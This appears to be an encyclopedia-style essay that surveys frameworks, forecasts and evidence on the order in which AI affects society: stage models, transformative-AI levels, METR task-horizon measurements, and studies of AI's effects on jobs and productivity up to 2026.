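# The order in which advanced AI may change society

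## Dividing AI's effects into stages

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of computing techniques that let machines do tasks that people use intelligence to do, such as reading, recognising objects and making decisions. It already affects offices, armies and laboratories, and many researchers expect later systems to affect them far more. They disagree about the order of these effects and about whether the early ones help to bring about the later ones.

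*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) divides AI's effects into a sequence that starts with augmentation, moves through automation and ends with the redesign of whole workflows. In augmentation, people keep control of the judgement and the accountability, as when an employee asks an AI model to draft an email, checks the draft and sends it. Augmentation spreads fast because nobody has to reorganise anything, but this also limits its gains, since the slow steps elsewhere in the workflow remain slow.

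On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. American planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture and proposes targets, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Officials said Pentagon investigators found that faulty intelligence, dated imagery and heavy reliance on AI contributed to the strike, which killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school on its own.

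A system that did research better than any human in every field would also be better at AI research than the people who build AI, and might improve its own successors faster than they could. Parts of such a system exist. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists AI runs that constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and others that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

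The email and the air strike are far apart only in the size of their effects. They date from the same time and are close in capability, meaning what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it. Klare reports that from late 2024 Maven drew on Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic that can also draft the email. The super-researcher has no date, so its place after them rests on a forecast.

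### Near, medium and long term

*Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019) divided most commentary on AI and society at the time into two clusters, based on how immediate the concern was. The larger cluster dealt with problems raised by applications already in use or close to it, such as biased algorithms, privacy, and liability for self-driving cars. The other dealt with the danger that extremely advanced AI might escape human control or end human life.

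Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, calls the two camps presentists and futurists. Presentists favour certainty. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Futurists care about extreme consequences, and often cite the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than people could be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it stayed under control. The dispute continues today between AI ethics and AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the "distraction argument" against AI safety, which is that concern about unlikely catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised groups already suffer.

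Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, looks for common ground in the period between the near and long term. Baum notes that "near" and "long" could refer to at least six things: calendar time, or the AI's feasibility, certainty, capability, impact or urgency. Baum defines the near term by feasibility and the long term by capability. Near-term AI already exists, or developers are actively building it along a clear path to deployment. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, though writers set the threshold differently. Medium-term AI is everything in between.

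The near term and the long term are defined by different criteria, so they can overlap in time. The earliest dates for human-level AI in the expert estimates that Baum collected fall within the near term. Baum defined the labels from the perspective of 2019–2020 and warned that the periods they refer to shift as years pass.

Baum's "medium-term AI hypothesis" holds that some intermediate period matters both to presentists, who focus on current AI, and to futurists, who focus on long-term AI. On this view, presentists should care because their issues continue into that period. For example, a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians today might be able to do so later. Futurists should care because developers will build AGI during it. The hypothesis would be wrong if the period were a "dead zone", too hard to predict to interest presentists and too ordinary to interest futurists.

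Support was mixed across the four areas that Baum examined. It was strong for governance institutions, which tend to last. The UN Security Council, for example, still has the permanent members it acquired after the Second World War. There was also some support in military planning, because planners keep equipment for decades. Cooperation among rival developers was ambiguous. For companies, the answer depended on whether research towards AGI would also bring short-term profit, which would make AGI harder to govern. Baum left that question open, but it looks less open now. Genewein and colleagues describe AGI as a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations, and several of those organisations sell access to the models they build along the way. However, Baum consulted no presentists or futurists, so the result concerns what they ought to find important, given their values.

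Parson and colleagues had defined a similar middle range by its effects. Its effects are larger in scale than those of the near term, as AI might coordinate more economic activity than any present firm or take over functions of legislatures and courts. Unlike at the far end, people still control the systems to a substantial degree.

This middle stage is the hardest to study, for reasons that Parson, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) give in a companion paper of the same title. Researchers can observe immediate effects. For the most distant stage, they can reason deductively, because they stipulate what a superhuman system would be like and assume that its properties outweigh any political or social conditions. The middle stage has not happened yet, and social conditions matter too much there to assume away. Parson and colleagues propose studying the actors who will make the decisions, along with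 their interests and the information they have. The contrast may slightly overstate how easy immediate effects are to study, because outsiders can lack a full record even of these. By September 2026, for example, the Pentagon had still not published its full investigation of Minab.

### Four dimensions behind two words

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone collected other researchers' definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" and found that the definitions mixed four separate dimensions.

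| Dimension | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate consequences for society | Consequences much further in the future |
| Certainty | Issues that researchers understand fairly well | Uncertain, speculative issues |
| Extremity | Impacts at all scales | Impacts that may be particularly large |

Each row is a spectrum. Capabilities and impacts concern time horizons, while certainty and extremity have more to do with why a researcher picks one problem over another. A single definition often mixes rows. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues as those society is grappling with today (impacts) and long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced (capabilities). A consequence of today's AI that becomes visible only in thirty years fits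 neither definition.

This confusion has muddled real debates. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it to arrive soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the dispute as a disagreement about how important and tractable the problem was at the time, which a survey about dates could not settle.

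### Three perspectives on advanced AI

Dimensions describe an effect but not its cause. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) distinguishes three perspectives on what advanced AI will be, and each suggests its own order of events.

The view closest to that of most economists treats AI as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, improves over time, finds many uses and changes most sectors. On this view, even mundane AI could lower labour's share of income, make repression easier and destabilize nuclear deterrence. General-purpose technologies tend to raise productivity only after many complementary inventions, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) includes this delay in its definition of the term. Local changes therefore come early and the large economic effect comes late, with no single machine marking the turning point. Responsibility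 is also diffuse. Dafoe compares AI to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change without any one party being responsible.

In the ecology perspective, the future contains many AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Superhuman ability arrives one service at a time, and people might lose their economic role gradually, with no date on which a machine took over. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) takes this view to its limit by placing the intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI) in the present, among interacting agents and mixed teams of people and machines. This stretches the term, because agents can cooperate very productively without any feedback loop that speeds up the next generation.

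The superintelligence perspective centres on one system, or a few, far beyond the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Dafoe finds it most useful where progress is very fast, for example after an intelligence explosion. The order of effects is then the reverse of that in the electricity example. AI research changes before most of the economy does, and the effects on work, science and war then come within a short period.

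The order also depends on where the threshold for superintelligence lies. Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of people. The imagined super-researcher, better than any individual scientist, might not meet it, and the period between AI surpassing each scientist and surpassing all of them together could itself be a stage.

Dafoe allows that more than one perspective may hold. The general-purpose-technology view, for example, may describe the economy and politics into which a superintelligence later arrives. Genewein and colleagues, including Dafoe, have since proposed a mechanism for this combination, which they call cognitive industrialisation. Each year, better hardware yields about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much work out of the same computing. Multiplying these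 rates and rounding down, they estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI task falls about fourfold a year, or a millionfold in ten years. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost just under $1,000. Cognitive work that AI can already do would become a commodity even if the best models stopped improving. The same trend in computing would also help developers train stronger models.

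All this assumes that the trends last, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may need far more computing power. They also accept that AGI could be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet. But they doubt that change will come in one great step when AGI arrives, and think a series of transformative changes is a better description.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes tests for whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies or breaking from it. By these tests, AI is still following the pattern if simple scaling models continue to predict its performance and if computing power, energy and data still limit it. The tests measure how smoothly AI progresses, which is a poor guide to the order of its effects. A capability can improve predictably and still reach, in one particular year, the point at which it replaces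 a profession or breaks a military defence. Governments may also be able to change the order through policy, which a curve fitted to past performance would not predict.

### Levels of transformative AI

The size of AI's effects needs its own scale. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found this definition useful because it does not require a humanlike machine, but thought it too coarse and proposed three levels. All three require "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources.

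*Narrowly transformative* AI makes such a change mainly in one domain. Nuclear weapons are the historical parallel, since they permanently changed war between great powers without remaking daily life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give mass surveillance and swarms of armed drones as AI examples, and they think wider use of existing systems could be enough to cause a change of this kind.

*Transformative* AI, in their sense, affects most of the important aspects of life, as electricity did. A rise in productivity across the economy would be a sign of it. Their candidates for transformative AI were computers that people operate through ordinary language and systems that learn to make decisions from stored records.

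*Radically transformative* AI shifts the basic measures of human progress, as the industrial revolution did for income and health. It could come from systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks, or that automate substantial parts of science. This top level matches Karnofsky's definition of "transformative AI", so that phrase can refer to two quite different amounts of change, depending on the writer.

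Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not treat the levels as a timetable, and history supports them. Nuclear weapons transformed war but did not lead, at least directly, to broader change, whereas steam power did. A sudden advance might also produce radical change without a smaller change first to serve as a warning. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone regard the whole question as underexplored, and add that no single technology seems to have caused a radical transformation alone. AI may be a partial exception, because it is a method that generates a cluster of technologies.

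### A present-day system with lasting effects

If a government connected face-recognition cameras to its police files this year, it would be using near-term AI by Baum's definition, because the technology already exists. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think this sort of surveillance could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments' ability to suppress dissent. If so, the effects of this near-term AI would last for generations.

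Baum gives the example of military equipment that stays in use for decades. The B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s and is due to fly through the 2050s, and some American nuclear weapon systems still used 8-inch floppy disks in 2016. An algorithm installed in the bomber now could remain in service for thirty years and would still be near-term AI. But how long equipment lasts doesn't determine how long its effects last. The old algorithm in the bomber might change nothing about war, while the police could replace every camera every five years and people would still fear being watched.

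Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, keep Baum's definitions, which they consider useful if precise. They trace causal paths from existing AI to catastrophe on the largest scale without AGI, through surveillance, shifts of power between states and damage to public information. They deliberately leave out the ways AI could reduce the same dangers, so their case shows that such paths exist but not whether AI on balance makes catastrophe more likely.

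There is good reason to doubt that the camera network's effects would last for generations. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that the outcome depends more on politics than on technology, and a government can fall. They also observe that more advanced AI might reverse changes that had seemed irreversible. So how long an early effect lasts depends on what comes later. The network might shape a society for a century if AI progress stalls. If far stronger systems arrive, it might last only ten years if someone uses them to dismantle it, or much longer if the government gets them first.

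A single scale from near term to long term cannot capture how AI's effects differ. An AI camera network starts early, needs only modest capability and may have a very large effect. An AI office assistant also starts early with modest capability, but its effect on any one task is small. An AI super-researcher needs extreme capability, has no known arrival date and would probably have an enormous effect. Time, capability and size of effect therefore have to be staged separately, and time has to include how long an effect lasts as well as when it begins. Someone who says that AI's military effects come "before" its economic ones may mean that they start sooner, need less capable systems or grow large sooner, and evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

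## Capability, deployment and effects on society

The start of an effect can mean several dates. In the report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three for any AI capability. *Capability existence* is when a system first has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* comes when widely used products or workflows include the capability, before it has broad effects on society. The *onset of societal transformation* comes when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

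Each capability has three dates: when AI first has it, when it is deployed, and when it affects society. AI that drafts emails passed the first two some years ago, while AI that finds new mathematical proofs has clearly passed only the first. The gaps between the dates can be long, because a company may hold a finished system back for legal or strategic reasons. A dangerous capability can also matter before anyone sells it. The first date may be hard to determine, because tests can establish narrow skills but a laboratory may not be able to verify the broad abilities that worry people most.

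Language models wrote most of the RAND report's prose from the researchers' outlines. The researchers checked the citations and corrected invented references and overstated claims, but at least one confusion remained about the best-known survey in the field.

### Forecasts of different events

Some forecasts about AI's timetable seem to disagree only because they are about different stages. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists forecast when the economy will change. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

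The distinction between capability and deployment explains less about the forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). The survey questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164. The 352 machine-learning researchers surveyed in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also forecast a long gap. They put full automation of labour 122 years away, much later than the point at which machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

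The RAND summary explains the later date for full automation by saying that it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues asked when occupations would become *automatable*, which depends on what machines could do, whether or not employers use them. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, and the dates for tasks and occupations should be close together. The 69-year gap is better evidence that experts answer differently when the wording changes, which is how Sarma and colleagues treat it in their chapter on surveys. It does not show that employers would take seven decades to deploy machines that can already do the work.

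Recent forecasts predict AGI sooner than older ones did. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many forecasters, was about 2070. By early 2026, it was about 2033. Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do, because it needs a question with an answer that someone can verify. The central estimate from models that project trends in computing power has also moved, from around 2050 to around 2030. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

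An analysis of a small set of old predictions found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. The survey's 2047 date fits this pattern, since it was 24 years away at the time. The Metaculus date has moved from fifty years away to seven, which suggests that forecasters are responding to something other than habit, but doesn't show that they are right.

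In the first results from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, published in November 2025, the median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". The experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The sceptical quarter had underrated AI's capability, but their forecasts of its effects on society could still turn out to be right.

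### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the fullest argument for a long gap between capability and transformation. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean small, and its claim is about how such technologies change society.

The argument begins by separating the invention of methods, the building of applications and their adoption, which proceed at different speeds. Narayanan's slides on the essay further divide adoption into early adoption and adaptation. Each step has a parallel in the history of factory electrification.

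| Stage | Example from AI | Parallel in factories |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | The dynamo and the electric motor |
| Products built on the methods | An AI code editor | Motors that a factory could buy |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | One large motor replaces the steam engine |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Owners rebuild the factory around many small motors |

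The next premise is that progress in methods does not show how useful the applications are. A model can pass a professional exam even if no product built on it does the professional's job well. Narayanan's slides describe a "big gap between models and products". On this view, a rising benchmark score is evidence about the first row of the table but only weak evidence about the other three.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption in safety-critical and other consequential work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators change slowly. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for example, still has to decide who is responsible for the system's mistakes, and may need a regulator's approval before using it.

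The last premise is that the large gains come from reorganisation. Many factory owners first used an electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that the steam engine had turned, and gained little. The gains came when each machine had its own motor, so that owners could place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. According to economic research that Sarma and colleagues cite, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after adoption began. If AI follows the same path, its effects on society will arrive over decades even if the methods improve very quickly.

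The argument therefore does not need AI progress to slow down. Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some users in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, because the thesis had never depended on how good one model was. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute it, so the thesis is hard to test with capability results of any kind. The evidence that could count against it concerns adoption and reorganisation, such as a consequential industry rebuilding its work around AI within a few years.

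### How fast AI spreads

One objection is that software does not spread the way electric motors did. A factory had to buy motors and install wiring, but an AI model can reach anyone with an internet connection, and an improved version can replace the old one overnight. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in late 2022.

It has since grown about tenfold. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). That figure included people using its models in other companies' products. In August ChatGPT alone passed a billion weekly users, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* (2026). By late September OpenAI put its total at 1.2 billion a week, and in October Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed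 a billion users a month. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, after growth slowed in late 2025, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026).

These numbers show that AI has reached individuals faster than almost any earlier product. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than they seem, because weekly use belongs in the third row of the table. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten a report has changed a habit, but their employer may not have changed the job, the size of the team or the way it approves reports. Data on employment and productivity would be more direct evidence about the fourth row.

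Sarma and colleagues raise a different objection, that the historical gaps may not hold because capable AI may help to deploy itself. Factory owners took decades to reorganise their factories around electric motors. An AI system might do much of the comparable work itself by writing the code that connects it to a firm's databases, rewriting the firm's procedures and training its staff. The strength of this objection depends on what causes the delay. AI could relieve a shortage of skilled labour for reorganisation, but it could not so easily shorten a delay caused by liability law or a regulator's timetable.

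OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some early evidence on the labour part. It reports how often the company's coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, finished different kinds of internal work on their own. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models for users. Writing that code is a small part of deployment, and it was among the kinds of work the agents did worst. However, the figures come from one company in 2026, and the agents' success rates are rising quickly.

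### Proofs and office work in late 2026

Uneven AI capability is usually called "jagged", meaning that a system far exceeds people at some tasks and falls short of them at others that look no harder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The management scholar Ethan Mollick called the same model "jagged AGI". This unevenness is a large part of why late 2026 is confusing, because a system that can settle questions that defeated mathematicians for over a century might seem able to do most office work.

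A single score is misleading when a model's abilities are uneven. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests of human intelligence to ten areas of ability, including reasoning, memory and perception, and scored models against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Sarma and colleagues note that the models' abilities were highly uneven, with critical deficits in areas such as long-term memory. A model that can't remember last week's work would be hard to use as an employee, even if its reasoning were superb.

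Much of the unevenness comes from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as it can with code or a formal proof. It works less well when success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Automatic checking also helps after training. A laboratory can run a model on a theorem a thousand times and keep any attempt that passes a proof checker, whereas a firm with a thousand draft strategies would have to pay someone to read them.

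METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has begun to measure how well they do work that is harder to check. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on skills relevant to AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some of the tasks called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

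In the same evaluation, METR rated the test designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. But models that improved this much in a year may not stay borderline for long, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

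### How long a task AI agents can finish

The most cited measure of AI agents is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent can complete with a given reliability. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not by how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

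p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter, at *h* × 4^(−1/β). With *β* equal to 1, for example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at two-hour tasks on average, but its chance varies from task to task, even within one narrow set of software tasks. Among those that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

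GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, task length grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every four and a half months.

METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its test suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Estimates of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models of late 2026 are extrapolated from the models' scores on broader capability indices.

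Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Most of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easy range and the later growth was not, so recent progress is more impressive than a straight line on METR's chart suggests.

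*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined how errors in the human completion times would affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but the post did not test for this bias.

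METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. The test tasks resemble what a new hire with no knowledge of the project could do, so they are easier than eight hours of an experienced employee's work. They come from a few technical fields. Unlike real work, they also don't involve other people or goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it.

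At OpenAI, between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In an earlier OpenAI report covering January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

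In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates in the style of METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR's professionals worked without context, and an expert in the same area might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. The 80% threshold also makes the contrast starker. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so a 50% threshold would give a horizon of roughly two hours.

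Naam is right that the charts are a poor guide to what an agent will do at work next week. They are less clearly a poor guide to the trend, since OpenAI's success rate on the longest of these tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Naam finds that real-world horizons at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts predict, but five months is a short time for judging a trend.

The OpenAI data also help separate two reasons why firms still need people. An agent may be unable to do a messy task, or it may be able to do the task but the firm has not reorganised to let it. Narayanan and Kapoor stress the second reason, but it can hardly explain much at OpenAI, where agents fail mostly because they lack the capability. In October the median researcher there made $2,400 worth of agent use a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In a staff survey, researchers' median answer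 was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

A hospital or a bank faces the same failures from AI agents as an AI company does, and also has to deal with regulators, old software and its division of labour. If agents get better at messy work, AI companies will probably be able to use the improvement within weeks, while other firms may take years. AI research would then be among the first kinds of work to change, well before most of the economy.

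## Effects on jobs and productivity so far

Outside the AI companies, AI can change work in four ways that are easy to confuse. At a translation agency, for example, AI *helps with a task* when a translator corrects a page drafted by a model. It *automates a task* when the model translates routine manuals and no translator reads the result. *Jobs disappear* if the agency then employs fewer translators. *The whole economy grows faster* if enough firms get more output from each hour of work. Each of these changes can happen without the next.

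Whether automation costs jobs depends partly on customers. As Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending on how demand responds. Suppose AI multiplies the number of pages each translator can finish by *A*, and the agency cuts its prices in the same proportion. If *ε* is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price, the agency sells *A*^ε times as many pages and needs

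A^ε / A = A^(ε−1)

times as many translators. If output per translator doubles and *ε* is 0.5, the agency needs 29% fewer translators. If *ε* is 1.5, it needs 41% more.

AI help with tasks is already widespread. In August 2025, 37% of American workers used generative AI, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026). People also use AI to automate tasks. Anthropic's Economic Index separates conversations in which the user hands over a whole task from those in which the user and the model work on it together, and both are common in its data. Economists still disagree about the effects on jobs and growth.

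### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence of lost work comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's monthly records of individual workers up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, a score of how much language models could affect an occupation's tasks, and divided them into five groups. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

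Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed occupations. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

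Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement across the economy. The gap among young workers is compatible with that finding because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample used by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks the same patterns monthly. Even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, an 11% fall would have removed only 0.8% of the sample's jobs in three and a half years.

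Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, and the number who left changed little. Job losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. Employment fell considerably among young software developers and customer service workers but rose among their older colleagues. Among home health aides, whose work is physical and personal, employment grew most for the youngest workers.

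Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this age pattern reflects two kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge can be learned from textbooks and written procedures, and it is most of what new graduates have to offer. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and mentorship. Language models learn from text, so they reproduce codified knowledge better than tacit knowledge. Employment has risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge.

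Several findings point towards AI as a cause. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. With their broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and they think other forces probably caused the earlier ones. The full 19% is therefore too high an estimate of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present it as a description of what happened and leave the cause open.

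### Graduate unemployment and the mix of jobs

If employers had largely stopped hiring beginners, new graduates should have struggled in the summer of 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) checks this using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households. The paper covers people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. It focuses on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

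Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to either group. Official unemployment counts only people who are looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted "sidelined" graduates, who want a job but are not searching. Including them raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

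The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has looked at the wider workforce. Its update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly tracked AI's arrival either.

Moder and Pommer (2026) of the European Central Bank found in *AI and the US labour market* that American employment had shifted away from occupations with a high risk of substitution by AI. Their index of this risk is high for occupations where AI can do much of the work and does little to complement the worker. A computer programmer and a computer science teacher are equally exposed to AI, for example, but the teacher's risk is lower because AI complements more of a teacher's tasks. Between 2019 and 2025, employment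 fell by more than 4% in high-risk occupations, such as economist and graphic designer, and grew by 13% in low-risk occupations, such as electrician and high school teacher.

Some of that difference could come from industries that were shrinking for other reasons, as when a manufacturer moves production abroad. Moder and Pommer therefore controlled for industry, and estimated that high-risk jobs grew by about 15 percentage points less than low-risk ones. They found no significant effect on wages. Their comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, and the gap began to open before the release and grew faster after it. Earlier AI, such as automated translation, may explain part of the early gap, since the index covers it too. Moder and Pommer also did not control for whether employers had adopted AI.

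### Why the studies disagree

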